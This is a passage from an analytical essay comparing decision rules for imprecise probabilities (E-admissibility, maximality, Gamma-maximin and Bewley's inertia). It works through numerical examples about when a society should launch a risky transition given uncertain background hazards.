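If the set also contains an even mixture of the two opinions, a delay of 13.9 years becomes E-admissible too. This mixture gives each expert's figure a probability of one half. If the hazard were instead known to be midway between the figures, at 0.0055, the best delay would be 13.4 years. With odds of nine to one in favour of the lower hazard the best delay is 24.6 years, and with nine to one in favour of the higher it is 8.8. If the set contains all the mixtures, every delay from 7.9 to 30.1 years is E-admissible again, although no function in the set gives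 any probability to a hazard between 0.001 and 0.01.

The other two rules give the same answer with or without mixtures. If the set contains just the two experts' opinions, a delay of 14 years is maximal because no single rival beats it on both functions. Any shorter delay is worse if the hazard is 0.001, and any longer one is worse if it is 0.01. *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* (Troffaes 2007) gives the general reason. An option that beats another on two functions also beats it on every average of the two, so adding averages never changes which options are maximal. Mixtures don't affect Gamma-maximin either, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value averaged.

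Which delays E-admissibility permits depends a good deal on whether the set of probability functions has to be convex. Levi required convexity. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, drop the requirement and regard this as a strength of their approach, which works out a credal set from the options a person is known to reject. Such information can leave a gap in the set. Suppose a society gives the higher hazard some probability q and the lower hazard the rest, and is sure it would reject 14 years if the only choices were 7.9, 14 and 30.1 years. We can infer only that, on each of its probability functions, at least one of the other two delays is better than 14 years. This is true only if q is below about 20% or above about 72%, so the remaining functions form two separate groups, and a mixture of one from each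 may fall in the gap.

Schervish and colleagues acknowledge that convexity is controversial, but they confine their comparison to decision-makers with settled values, for whom they think it is uncontroversial. In the two-expert example, convexity seems reasonable if the society treats the disagreement as a reason to take all the intermediate odds seriously, but it is harder to justify if the society has some reason to think that one expert or the other must be nearly right about both the odds and the hazard. A planner who reports "anything from 8 to 30 years" from two point estimates has already assumed convexity.

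### Dates that are maximal but never best

In cases 1 and 2, E-admissibility and maximality agree and the Gamma-maximin date is E-admissible, but neither is guaranteed in general. Schervish and colleagues illustrate this with three options and two possible states. Option f yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, g yields the reverse, and h yields 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

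Whatever that probability is, at least one of f and g has an expected value of 0.5 or more. Option h is therefore never best, and only f and g are E-admissible. All three options are maximal, since h beats f under some probability functions and beats g under others. Gamma-maximin picks h even though it is not E-admissible, because the lowest expected value of h is 0.4, while that of f or g is 0.25.

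The same thing can happen with launch dates. Suppose safety progress is slow, with λ = 0.02, and the society is undecided between two accounts of its situation. On the "hostile world" account, the background hazard is 0.05 and the initial transition risk is 10%. On the "hard transition" account, the hazard is 0.001 and the initial risk is 90%. The credal set contains both accounts and all their mixtures.

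| Choice | Survival in a hostile world | Survival with a hard transition |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90% | 10% |
| Wait 18.4 years | 37% | 37% |
| Wait 147 years | under 1% | 82% |
| Toss a fair coin between now and 147 years | 45% | 46% |

Launching now is best if the world is hostile, and waiting 147 years is best if the transition is hard. Gamma-maximin picks a delay of 18.4 years, which gives a 37% chance of survival in either case. This delay is not E-admissible because, whatever odds the society gives the two accounts, at least one of launching now and waiting 147 years has an expected survival probability of at least 45%. The only E-admissible choices are to launch now or to wait between about 145 and 147 years, although every delay from zero to 147 years is maximal.

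Waiting 18.4 years does at least as well as launching now only if the hostile world has a probability of 34% or less, and at least as well as waiting 147 years only if that probability is 55% or more. No single probability function meets both conditions, so a rule that requires one function for all comparisons excludes this delay. Maximality permits it because it allows a different function for each comparison. Jansen and colleagues propose a rule in between, which permits a maximal option if the functions that support it against its rivals are close enough together. The decision-maker chooses how close they have to be.

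Gamma-maximin picks an E-admissible date in cases 1 and 2 because the same state is worst at every positive delay, and the date it picks is best in that state. With the two accounts, the worst state depends on the delay, since a hard transition is worse for delays of less than 18.4 years and a hostile world is worse for longer ones. The example is deliberately extreme, and the gap in the E-admissible dates would start to fill if the society also took intermediate accounts seriously. For example, a state with a hazard of 0.01 and an initial risk of 50% would make a delay of 20.3 years best.

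The two rules disagree about the middle date. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends E-admissibility by comparing two versions of a bet. In both, the decision-maker can bet on either of two opposite outcomes or decline, and any probability for the outcomes is allowed. In the first version, a bet gains $55 if it wins and loses $45 if it doesn't. Declining is never best, because one bet or the other always has an expected gain of at least $5. In the second version the gain is $45 and the loss $55, so declining is best when each outcome has a probability between 45% and 55%. E-admissibility therefore permits declining only in the second version. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, which Levi considers a serious defect. He objects that maximality depends only on which of two options is better under each probability function, and not on how much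 better it is.

He also argues that nobody should choose an option that is best on none of the probability functions they still allow, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out.

E-admissibility has its own awkward feature, which Levi accepts. If the only dates available were now and 18.4 years, both would be E-admissible, and the same is true of 18.4 and 147 years. But if all three are available, 18.4 years is no longer E-admissible. A defender of maximality can fairly ask why it should become unacceptable when neither alternative is better on every permitted function. Levi answers that an E-admissible option only has to be best on some permitted function, so choosing it doesn't commit anyone to a ranking that must stay the same when the options change.

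The coin toss in the table gives another argument for E-admissibility. It has a higher survival probability than the 18.4-year delay on both accounts, and hence on every mixture of them. Troffaes makes this argument with the coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Gamma-maximin picks a sure payment of 2.35 in that case, but a lottery with a one-fifth chance of the tails bet and a four-fifths chance of the mixed bet has an expected payment of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. An E-admissible option is best on at least one probability function, and a weighted average of other options can't be better on that function, so no lottery can beat it in this way.

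Walley showed that E-admissibility and maximality coincide whenever the credal set is closed and convex and lotteries over the options also count as options. Schervish and colleagues prove this again and extend it to open convex sets, provided the options are all the lotteries over some finite list. The two rules also coincide when there are only two options, even without lotteries.

The condition on the edges of the set matters. Schervish and colleagues construct a convex set that is neither open nor closed, with an option that would tie for best at one point on the boundary. The option is E-admissible if and only if the set includes that point. Maximality permits the option whether or not the set includes the point, even when all the lotteries are available.

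The rules agree in cases 1 and 2 because the survival curves are single-peaked and because, for every delay in the range, the sets contain a function on which that delay is best. The results that require convexity don't apply here, since a range of dates isn't convex in the sense they need. For example, waiting 15 years is not a lottery between launching now and waiting 30.

Levi thinks that decisions in which every lottery is available are the exception. If they were the norm, he points out, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. His doubt seems especially apt here, because a society would have to toss a coin between launching today and waiting a century and a half, and then carry out the result. If it can't commit itself to that, the coin toss is not a real alternative, and the case against the middle date must depend on Levi's more general argument that one should choose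 something that is best on at least one permitted function.

### What the wrong date costs

E-admissibility doesn't rank the dates in a permitted range, though their results can differ. In case 1, if the society launches at 7.9 years and the true hazard is 0.001, its survival probability is 90.2%, about 6 percentage points lower than the 96.1% it would have had by waiting until 30.1 years. If it waits until 30.1 years and the true hazard is 0.01, its survival probability is 73.3%, about 11 points lower than the 84.0% it would have had by launching at 7.9 years.

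With these inputs, launching too late is a worse mistake than launching too early. Waiting the extra 22 years reduces the transition risk from about 9% to 1% whatever the hazard is. For a society that has survived the first 7.9 years, the chance of a background catastrophe during those extra years is 2% if the hazard is 0.001 and 20% if it is 0.01. Launching at 14 years avoids most of the loss from either mistake. Compared with the best launch date for each hazard, it lowers the chance of survival by a little over 2 percentage points if the hazard is 0.001 and a little over 1 point if it is 0.01.

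The possible losses are much larger in case 2. If μ = 0.001, λ = 0.02 and p0 = 0.5, launching now gives a 50% chance of survival, and the best delay, 117.6 years, gives 84.7%. If μ = 0.01, λ = 0.02 and p0 = 0.1, waiting 117.6 years gives a 30.6% chance of survival, compared with 90% for launching now. The Gamma-maximin delay of 20.3 years does about 19 percentage points worse than the best delay in the first situation and about 14 points worse than launching now in the second.

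## The view that any delay in the range may be chosen

In case 1, E-admissibility permits every delay from 7.9 to 30.1 years and does not rank them. Levi thinks that, as far as expected value is concerned, the society has no more work to do before it chooses. It should not launch outside this range, and it may launch at any time within it.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, calls an available option permitted if it is E-admissible, prohibited if it isn't, and obligatory if it is the only E-admissible option. With a precise probability, the society in case 1 would have one obligatory date. With its credal set, it has no obligatory date but must still choose a date in the range. The choice among those dates is, in Levi's word, "optional" as far as expected utility goes. He allows further tests, such as one for security, but doesn't require them.

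### Suspense between probability functions

The view depends on what it means to be undecided between probability functions. Ordinary doubt, which people with precise probabilities can also have, is about what is true, for instance whether the hazard is 0.001 or 0.01. Someone who rules out either figure may be mistaken. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, describes a different state, in which a person is undecided about which odds to use when calculating expected values. He holds that the odds are neither true nor false. A function is permissible if the person has not ruled out using it.

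The two kinds of doubt can differ in extent. Suppose the society is sure that the hazard is either 0.001 or 0.01, and is prepared to give the higher figure any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Both hazards remain possible, but the E-admissible delays now run only from 8.8 to 24.6 years.

Why not say that one of the functions is the true one and the society doesn't know which? Levi's answer is an argument that he finds in the work of the statistician L. J. Savage. He illustrates it with a tennis match, but it works equally well with the hazard. Suppose there are just two candidate functions, one giving the higher hazard a probability of 90% and the other giving it 10%. If one of them is true, the society can ask how probable it is that the first is the true one. Call the answer x. The society's overall probability for the higher hazard is then

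0.9x + 0.1(1 − x).

If x is one half, this comes to 50%, which was not one of the two candidates, and 13.9 years is the only best delay. The formula gives 90% or 10% only if x is 1 or 0, when the society has no doubt. Doubt about which function is true therefore reduces to a single probability. Savage and Bruno de Finetti accepted that a rational person has only one function. Levi instead concludes that suspense between functions is not doubt about which one is true. He concedes that he may not have covered every way round the argument.

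On his account, a person who discards a permissible function therefore runs no risk of error. An opponent could ask why the society shouldn't then discard functions until only one date is left. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, answers that on poor evidence a definite number may be "unwarranted and arbitrary", which means that a function can lack support even though it can't be false.

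The same paper distinguishes indeterminate probabilities from imprecisely known ones. On what Levi calls the "black box" reading, a person has, or is committed to having, one precise probability function that nobody has managed to measure, and each function in the set is a guess about which one it is. On his own "permissibility" reading, the person's state may itself include several functions, and better measurement would only reveal that there are several.

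If the society has one hidden probability function, its beliefs support a single delay somewhere between 7.9 and 30.1 years, and a choice of 20 years could easily be wrong by those beliefs. If its probabilities are indeterminate, there is no such delay for it to discover by examining its beliefs more closely.

It also matters for other decisions. A delay of 20 years is best if the hazard is about 0.28% a year. A society that treats 0.28% as its estimate of the hazard should use the same number when it decides how much to spend on pandemic defences. A society with indeterminate probabilities can launch after 20 years and still plan its defences on the assumption that the hazard is 1%. Levi explains Ellsberg's urn in the same way. In each pair of bets, both are E-admissible, so a person who bets on red and later on "not red" has not revealed conflicting preferences.

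This freedom extends only to decisions that the society faces separately, which limits how incoherent its choices can be. If it has to settle the launch date and the defence budget together, it must choose a combination of the two that is best on a single function in the set.

Levi also thinks that the usual demand for a precise probability has lost its original support. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (2007), he recounts that some earlier writers hoped logic and evidence would together fix the same probabilities for every rational person. Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage rejected that hope but still required each person to have one precise probability function. Levi distinguishes the probabilities that logic requires from those it only permits. If logic permits many functions on the same evidence, the requirement to adopt exactly one needs a separate argument.

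Suspending judgment also helps people who disagree. If one planner relies on a hazard of 0.001 and another on 0.01, neither can argue from their own figure without assuming what the other denies. They can both treat the two functions as permissible while they look for more evidence, and if they have to act before finding any, they still share the permitted range. Levi similarly claims, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, that people can defend a change in their prior probabilities without begging the question only if they allow indeterminacy.

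### Rejecting dates and endorsing them

A decision rule keeps some options and discards others. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley distinguishes two ways of understanding this. On the strong interpretation, the options kept are all equally good, and the chooser should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak interpretation, the chooser should reject the discarded options, but those that remain need not be equally good. Bradley compares this to a vegetarian striking every meat dish off a menu.

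Bradley examines the main decision rules for sets of probabilities and finds none that both supports the strong interpretation and reliably gives advice. One of his examples compares two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second always pays a tiny sum, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet seems a poor choice, but it does slightly better than the first if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, so neither maximality nor E-admissibility rules it out. Bradley therefore treats surviving a rule as necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable choice.

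He prefers maximality to E-admissibility, partly because E-admissibility can rule out an option when others are added. But he is more cautious about maximality than some others who use it. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, an online forum post, states the rule simply as permission to choose any option that one does not disprefer to another.

Levi's permissions are stronger than Bradley's non-rejections, though they aren't endorsements in the strong sense. The difference matters for the 117.6-year delay in case 2, which is best only at one extreme combination of the inputs. On Levi's view, expected value permits the society to wait that long. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to ask whether the evidence leaves open a function that puts all its weight on that combination. Bradley's weaker reading lets the society keep the function and still judge the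 delay unreasonable. This reading is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish that the society may choose any delay in the range.

### Permitted dates are not equally good

If the permitted dates were equally good, a small advantage for one of them would settle the choice. Suppose that in case 1 a rival state offers to help with a launch, but only in year 10, and that its help would raise the survival probability by half a percentage point whatever the hazard is. A society that had been indifferent between the permitted dates would then have to choose year 10.

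The bonus eliminates every launch date before year 10. Even with a hazard of 0.01, the case most favourable to an early launch, launching in year 10 with the bonus gives a survival probability of 84.3%, compared with 84.0% for launching at 7.9 years. But if the hazard is 0.001, year 10 gives 92.2%, while waiting 30.1 years gives 96.1%. E-admissibility still permits year 10 and every delay from about 14.3 to 30.1 years.

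Maximality also keeps the delays from about 10.8 to 14.3 years. A delay of 12 years shows why the rules differ. It beats a 10-year delay that carries the bonus if the hazard is below about 0.0043, but at any hazard that low the best delay is nearly 16 years or longer. At a hazard of 0.0064, where 12 years was best before the bonus was added, 10 years is now better. So 12 years is no longer best on any function, although no single other delay beats it on all of them.

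| Bonus for year 10 | E-admissible delays | Maximal delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 to 30.1 years | 7.9 to 30.1 years |
| 0.5 points | 10 years, and 14.3 to 30.1 | 10 years, and 10.8 to 30.1 |
| 2 points | 10 years, and 20.3 to 30.1 | 10 years, and 13.9 to 30.1 |
| 4.5 points | 10 years | 10 years |

The bonus has to reach about 4.4 percentage points before year 10 is the only permitted date. With a bonus of 2 points, the society may still turn down the rival's help and launch in year 25, even though the help would raise its chance of survival in year 10 on every function in the set.

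Levi calls options like these "noncomparable". Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had taken his theory to imply that two admissible options are equally good. Levi replied that both may be admissible when "neither is better than the other or as good as the other". Expected utility can't decide between two options whether they are equally good or noncomparable, so the difference is easy to miss until one option improves slightly.

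Bradley has a similar example with bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £10 on heads, another pays £10 on tails, and the rules permit either. Adding a third bet that pays £11 on heads and £1 on tails rules out the first bet but not the second. Some theorists would call this inconsistent, since the first two bets were both acceptable and only one still is. Bradley thinks their objection makes sense only when a single scale measures all the options. He borrows a comparison from the economist Robert Sugden, in which one racing car is faster, another is easier to manoeuvre, and which of them wins depends on whether other cars are on the track.

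Launch dates also have different advantages. An early launch spares the society years of background hazard, and a late one makes the transition itself safer. The credal set doesn't determine how much each advantage matters relative to the other.

### Two ways of picking a date

Suppose the society settles on 20 years because a treaty expires then, or because 20 is a round number. Neither reason bears on the hazard, but the choice still complies with E-admissibility, because the rule applies only to the date, not to the reason for choosing it. If the society values launching before the treaty expires, that value belongs in the calculation, where it works like the bonus for year 10, but a preference for round numbers need not have any value.

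A coin toss is different, even when both dates it might select are E-admissible. The table gives the survival probabilities in case 1 for a fair toss between delays of 7.9 and 30.1 years, and for a fixed delay of 14 years.

| Plan | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.003 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at 7.9 years | 90.2% | 88.8% | 84.0% |
| Launch at 30.1 years | 96.1% | 90.5% | 73.3% |
| Toss a coin between them | 93.1% | 89.6% | 78.7% |
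| Launch at 14 years | 93.7% | 91.2% | 82.6% |

The 14-year delay is better than the toss at every hazard in the interval, and therefore on every function in the credal set. So the toss is neither E-admissible nor maximal. Bradley gives a simpler case with three options. One bet wins 2 in one state and loses 2 in the other, a second bet has the payoffs reversed, and the third option is a sure payment of 1. No option beats either bet in both states, but a fair toss between the two bets has an expected value of zero in each state, which is worse than the sure payment.

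This is consistent with the earlier example of a hostile world and a hard transition, where a coin toss between launching now and waiting 147 years beat the 18.4-year compromise on both accounts. The cases differ in how good the compromise is. Levi's discussion of a "second worst" option gives a way to test whether a compromise is good enough. Two allied leaders, George and Tony, must agree on what to do about a war. George thinks it best to stay the course and worst to leave at once, and Tony thinks the reverse. Both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. They agree about the value of each outcome and disagree only about the probabilities.

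Levi scales each leader's expected values so that the best option scores 1 and the worst 0. If the phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both leaders, it is second worst. No weighted average of their probabilities then makes it best, so E-admissibility prohibits it. If it scores at least 0.5 for both, some average makes it at least as good as either alternative, so it is permitted. A fair toss between the two extremes scores 0.5 for each leader, so an option is second worst when the toss beats it on both leaders' probabilities. The 18.4-year delay is second worst. The 14-year delay scores about 0.60 at the lowest hazard in case 1 and 0.87 at the highest, so it beats the toss.

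Suppose two political parties are equally likely to win the next election, and one promises to launch at 7.9 years and the other at 30.1. A society that leaves the date to the election has the same survival probability, on every function in its credal set, as one that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two dates. It would do better on every function by agreeing in advance to launch at 14 years. Both parties' dates are E-admissible, so the mistake is leaving the choice between them to chance.

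### Whether the chooser has a reason

The obvious objection to Levi's view is that it gives the society no reason to choose one permitted date over another. A shopper choosing between two identical tins has no reason to prefer either, but the choice makes no difference. In case 1, launching at the wrong end of the range can lower the chance of survival by up to 11 percentage points. If the public asks why the launch will be in year 20 and not year 10, an official can say that the rule permits year 20, but it also permits year 10. The official can't even say that the two dates are equally good, because they are noncomparable.

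Defenders of the view can reply that a theory of choice should not supply a reason where the evidence provides none. An official with a precise probability could derive a delay of 20 years from a hazard of 0.28% a year, but that derivation is only as good as the grounds for the 0.28%. If the evidence supports a hazard of 0.5% equally well, the official could just as easily have derived a delay of about 14 years. The choice is still arbitrary, but this is harder to see because the official is choosing a hazard instead of a date. More thought need not remove the arbitrariness. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, observes that a probability may stay imprecise despite reflection if no new information arrives.

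The official does have some reasons for choosing year 20. Waiting 20 years is better than waiting 50 at every hazard in the interval. The official can also say that year 20 would be ruled out if new evidence showed that the hazard was at least 0.5% a year, because no delay much longer than 14 years would then be E-admissible.

This seems a good reply to someone who wants the society to adopt a precise probability just so that it has a reason. It is less effective against someone who thinks the society should choose within the range for another kind of reason, such as caution. Levi does not object to a society that does so, but he rejects the claim that rationality requires every society to be cautious in the same way. He thinks this claim confuses a commitment to particular values with a requirement of coherent choice.

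## Breaking the tie by caution or by default

A society that finds the permitted range too wide can add a second rule for choosing within it. It might cautiously choose the date that does best if things go badly, or it might keep its existing plan unless there is a clear case for changing it.

### Security as a second test

Levi applies his tests in a fixed order, and each later test compares only the options that passed the earlier ones. Schervish and colleagues call such a theory lexicographic. The first test is E-admissibility. If several options pass, the decision-maker may then compare them by security, meaning how good each option's worst case is.

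An option's worst case depends on how one divides up its possible consequences. Levi describes three ways to do this for a bet on a tennis match between players of unknown ability. If one divides by outcome, the worst case is losing the stake. If one divides by the true chance that the player one bets on will win, the worst case is the expected payoff at the lowest possible value of that chance. One can also treat the bet as having a single consequence, that one player or the other wins, and its security, or worst-case value, is then as indeterminate as its expected value.

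These are the corresponding results for case 1, where the hazard lies between 0.001 and 0.01:

| How the society divides the consequences | Security level of a delay | Delays that remain |
|---|---|---|
| By outcome (survival or catastrophe) | Zero for every delay | 7.9 to 30.1 years |
| By the true hazard | Survival probability at the worst hazard | 7.9 years |
| Not at all | As indeterminate as its expected value | 7.9 to 30.1 years |

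Dividing by outcome fails because catastrophe is possible whatever date the society chooses. Levi mentions a more refined version that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst cases, but here the second-worst case is survival, which has the same value at every date. Giving some credit for the years people live before a catastrophe wouldn't help either, because catastrophe could come almost immediately under any plan, whether from a failed launch today or, if the society waits, from a background catastrophe tomorrow.

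Dividing the possibilities by the true hazard settles the date. The reading Levi adopts in 1999 "to fix ideas" also settles it, by defining an option's security level as its lowest expected value over the credal set. The two approaches agree in case 1 because the credal set includes a probability function that assigns probability 1 to the highest hazard.

Levi thinks it foolish to insist that one way of measuring security is uniquely rational. In 1974 he favoured dividing by outcome, but four years later he withdrew the suggestion that reason requires it. He now treats the choice as an expression of the agent's values. This choice can change which bets security favours in Ellsberg's urn. Every bet on the urn can lose, so dividing by outcome leaves the bets tied. If one divides by the urn's possible contents instead, security favours red and "not red", the bets many people choose, because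 only those two have known odds.

A society that launches at 7.9 years "for safety's sake" has therefore made two value judgements. It cares about security, and it measures security by the chance of survival at the worst hazard. The second judgement seems reasonable, since the other two measures of security don't distinguish between the dates.

### Caution after expected value, or instead of it

Gamma-maximin can also be used alone, without an earlier test. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed this, and Walley allows Gamma-maximin as one way to choose when maximality leaves several options. In cases 1 and 2, testing for E-admissibility first makes no difference, because the Gamma-maximin date is E-admissible.

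Applying Levi's first test before comparing security levels makes a large difference when the society is undecided between a hostile world and a hard transition. Gamma-maximin on its own picks the 18.4-year delay, which gives a 37% chance of survival on either account, but Levi's first test removes that option. Of the remaining dates, launching now has the highest security level, at only 10%, which is the chance of survival if the transition is hard.

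This result is uncomfortable for a procedure whose second step is meant to express caution. Discussing a similar choice between three bets, Levi answers that someone who knew which hypothesis was true would never choose the compromise. That is correct, but the society doesn't know which one is true, and a cautious person might value the compromise for that reason. Levi's position depends on the prior claim that one shouldn't choose an option that isn't best on any permitted function. Anyone who rejects that claim has little reason to leave security to the second step.

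The order also makes the choice depend on options that the society doesn't take. If the available delays are zero, 18.4 and 147 years, Levi's procedure selects launching now. If waiting 147 years becomes impossible, waiting 18.4 years is E-admissible again, and the procedure selects it on grounds of security. Gärdenfors and Sahlin regarded this kind of reversal as a strong objection to Levi's procedure, and their rule avoids it by ranking every option on a single scale. Levi replied that the objection depends on the assumption that an admissible option must be the best one.

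Levi's order has an advantage when the society has some evidence about which hazard is more likely. Suppose it is sure that the hazard is either 0.001 or 0.01 and gives the higher figure a probability between 10% and 50%. The E-admissible delays then run from 13.9 to 24.6 years, and Levi's procedure selects 13.9. If the society skipped the first test and measured security by the worst possible hazard, it would launch at 7.9 years, as if the higher figure were certain. Levi objects that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory, as he interprets it, can likewise ignore what the decision-maker believes about the competing hypotheses. A Gamma-maximin rule applied to the credal set avoids this objection and also selects 13.9 years.

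A society that launches at 7.9 years for security need not believe that the hazard is 1% a year. The statistician Abraham Wald showed that, under certain conditions, the cautious option is also the best one on a "least favourable" probability function, which in case 1 assigns that hazard probability 1. But Levi says that his use of security is "not a counsel of pessimism", because the society turns to it only after using its beliefs to rule out as many options as it can.

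### Which way caution points

In case 1, a cautious society launches as early as the permitted range allows, but it waits as long as the range allows if only the initial transition risk, p0, is uncertain. Suppose p0 lies between 0.05 and 0.5, with μ = 0.005 and λ = 0.1. The permitted delays then run from about half a year to 23.5 years. The worst case at every date is an initial risk of 50%, so a society using Gamma-maximin waits 23.5 years.

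If the initial risk is 50%, waiting 23.5 years instead of half a year before launching raises the probability of survival from 52.3% to 84.7%. If the initial risk is only 5%, the longer wait lowers it from 95.0% to 88.5%. The gain from caution in the first case is about five times the loss in the second.

Each row of the next table gives the uncertain inputs, with the others fixed, and the date that Gamma-maximin picks from the permitted range:

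| Uncertain inputs | Fixed inputs | Permitted range | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ from 0.001 to 0.01 | p0 = 0.2, λ = 0.1 | 7.9 to 30.1 years | 7.9 years |
| p0 from 0.05 to 0.5 | μ = 0.005, λ = 0.1 | 0.5 to 23.5 years | 23.5 years |
| μ from 0.001 to 0.01, p0 from 0.05 to 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | now to 39.2 years | 17.0 years |
| λ from 0.01 to 0.1 | μ = 0.001, p0 = 0.2 | 30.1 to 79.7 years | 78.8 years |
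| λ from 0.005 to 0.1 | μ = 0.001, p0 = 0.2 | 30.1 to 79.7 years | 36.5 years |
| λ from 0.004 to 0.1 | μ = 0.001, p0 = 0.2 | now to 79.7 years | now |

The last three rows differ only in the slowest rate of safety progress that the society takes seriously. If that rate is 1% a year, a cautious society waits almost 79 years so that even slow progress has time to work. If it is 0.4%, a cautious society launches at once, because in the worst case waiting achieves too little to justify the exposure. Two planners who agree about everything else, including the use of Gamma-maximin, could therefore choose launch dates almost 79 years apart because of a difference of 0.6 percentage points in this rate.

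Some of the mathematical literature on stopping problems may seem to contradict this. *A Class of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (Alvarez and Christensen, 2019) proves that greater ambiguity makes a cautious decision-maker stop sooner. In the paper's model, the decision-maker watches a randomly changing quantity and may stop at any moment to collect a payoff that depends on its current value. They choose when to stop by maximising the lowest expected payoff over a set of probability functions. Enlarging the set can lower but never raise the worst-case value of continuing, and it doesn't change the payoff from stopping at once. So wherever stopping was already the right choice, it still is.

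The proof depends on the decision-maker always knowing what they would get by stopping. This holds in Case 1, where the society knows the transition risk at every date and is unsure only about the danger of waiting. When p0 or λ is uncertain, the society doesn't know how risky the transition would be at the time of launch, so the proof no longer applies.

"Err on the side of caution" is therefore advice about timing only once someone specifies which input is in doubt. People who fear the transition more than they fear other catastrophes may take it as an argument for delay, while people who fear the other catastrophes more may take it as an argument for haste. Both groups could be applying the same rule correctly to different credal sets.

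### Keeping the plan unless there is a clear case against it

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which first circulated in 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a way to choose that relies on a status quo and doesn't measure security. A person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher on every probability function in the set, so some options may be left unranked. Bewley then adds an assumption of inertia, which is that the person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo.

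The preference alone can't select a date in case 1. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) distinguishes options that are maximal under Bewley's preferences from those that are optimal, meaning at least as good as every other option on every function. In case 1, none of the delays is optimal.

Inertia breaks the tie only once someone specifies the status quo. Suppose the society is waiting and treats a little more waiting as the default. It then launches only when launching beats further waiting on every function. Before 30.1 years, a short extra wait is still worthwhile if the hazard is 0.001, so the society keeps waiting. At 30.1 years, launching beats further waiting on every function, and the society launches.

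Now suppose that a launch project is already under way and the default is to complete it. The society postpones only if postponing is better on every function. A short postponement meets this condition for the first 7.9 years. After that, postponing would be a mistake if the hazard is 0.01, so the project goes ahead. The two societies launch 22 years apart, although they have the same evidence, values and rule. In case 2, the society that launches by default does so today, and the other launches 117.6 years from now.

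These results assume that the society reconsiders in small steps. If it compares whole plans once, the default works differently. Each row below gives the delays that are maximal and also better than the default on every function in case 1, or the default itself if no delay is better:

| Default plan | Delays that remain |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 7.9 to 19.4 years |
| Launch in 20 years | 20 years |
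| Launch in 50 years | 18.1 to 30.1 years |
| Never launch | 7.9 to 30.1 years |

A default date within the permitted range, 7.9 to 30.1 years, decides the choice because no other date does better on every function. This holds regardless of why someone first put that date in a plan. A default outside the range can narrow the range or have no effect.

Bewley recognises that the status quo is hard to identify, and he offers three versions of inertia. In the first, the status quo is what a person planned before an unforeseen alternative appeared. This fits a society that never expected to be able to make the transition, but the default is then "never launch", which excludes no date in the range. In the second, people can foresee new alternatives, provided that choices among them don't interact with other choices. Launch dates violate this condition, since a launch in year 10 rules out a launch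 in year 20. In the third, looser version, people continually make approximate plans and abandon them only when they judge that an improvement requires it. Bewley thinks this is probably the version to use in applications, and it best fits a government with a launch schedule.

### The case for a default

One argument for inertia is that it makes plans stable. Suppose the society in case 1 plans to launch in year 14, pays a little to move the launch to year 25, and then pays again to move it back. Neither date is better on every function, so each change might seem acceptable, but the society ends up with its original plan and less money. If it had required a clear improvement before each change, it would have stayed with year 14. Bewley uses inertia in this way to answer the charge that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited by a "money pump", a cycle of trades that each cost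 them a little.

Another argument for a default rule concerns the burden of proof. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the chooser that it is wrong. They represent objective rationality by Bewley's unanimity condition. Under a default rule, people who want a change must meet the objective standard, while those who defend the existing plan only have to meet the subjective one. This seems sensible for a public project that affects everyone, at least if the society has chosen its default well.

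The same paper uses a kind of default to derive Gamma-maximin. In its derivation, the society in case 1 is offered a lottery with a known chance of survival in place of a 30.1-year delay. It takes the lottery unless the delay is at least as good on every function. It would take a known chance of 75%, since the delay gives only 73.3% if the hazard is 0.01, but it would refuse 70%. The delay is therefore worth a known chance of 73.3%, its lowest expected value. Ranking all delays by this value gives Gamma-maximin, with 7.9 years at the top, worth 84.0%.

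So the cautious rule also privileges options with known odds. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption and that many people find the resulting rule extreme. A society that is never offered a lottery with known odds may wonder why a comparison with one should determine its launch date.

### Who chooses the default?

The main objection to inertia is that it lets an earlier choice settle the matter, and nobody may have made that choice deliberately. A company can make its own schedule the status quo by starting to build early, while a treaty that bans launches until every signatory agrees to lift the ban makes waiting the status quo. If each side then says the other must prove its case, we can't use the rule to decide which is right.

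Appealing to inertia may also make a known bias look respectable. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) ran experiments in which people stuck with the status quo disproportionately often. They also found a substantial status quo bias in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. If people keep old plans out of habit, inertia describes their behaviour, but that is no evidence that they choose well.

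Bewley concedes that rationality permits inertia but does not require it, and that it would be "equally rational" to choose a plan that one can't rank against the status quo. On this view, a society can keep its date without being irrational, but a society that prefers another permitted date is given no reason not to switch.

Inertia can even preserve a date that Levi would prohibit. If the society undecided between the hostile world and the hard transition already plans to launch in 18.4 years, it keeps that plan, because no other single date is better on both accounts.

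A better defence of a particular default is that it carries information. If experts chose a 20-year schedule after studying the hazards, and their reasons are no longer fully available, a later government has some grounds for deferring to them. It should then treat the schedule as evidence, and remove some functions from the credal set or change the ones that remain. It has no such grounds if the schedule reflects only when the funding arrived.

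## Choosing one probability function

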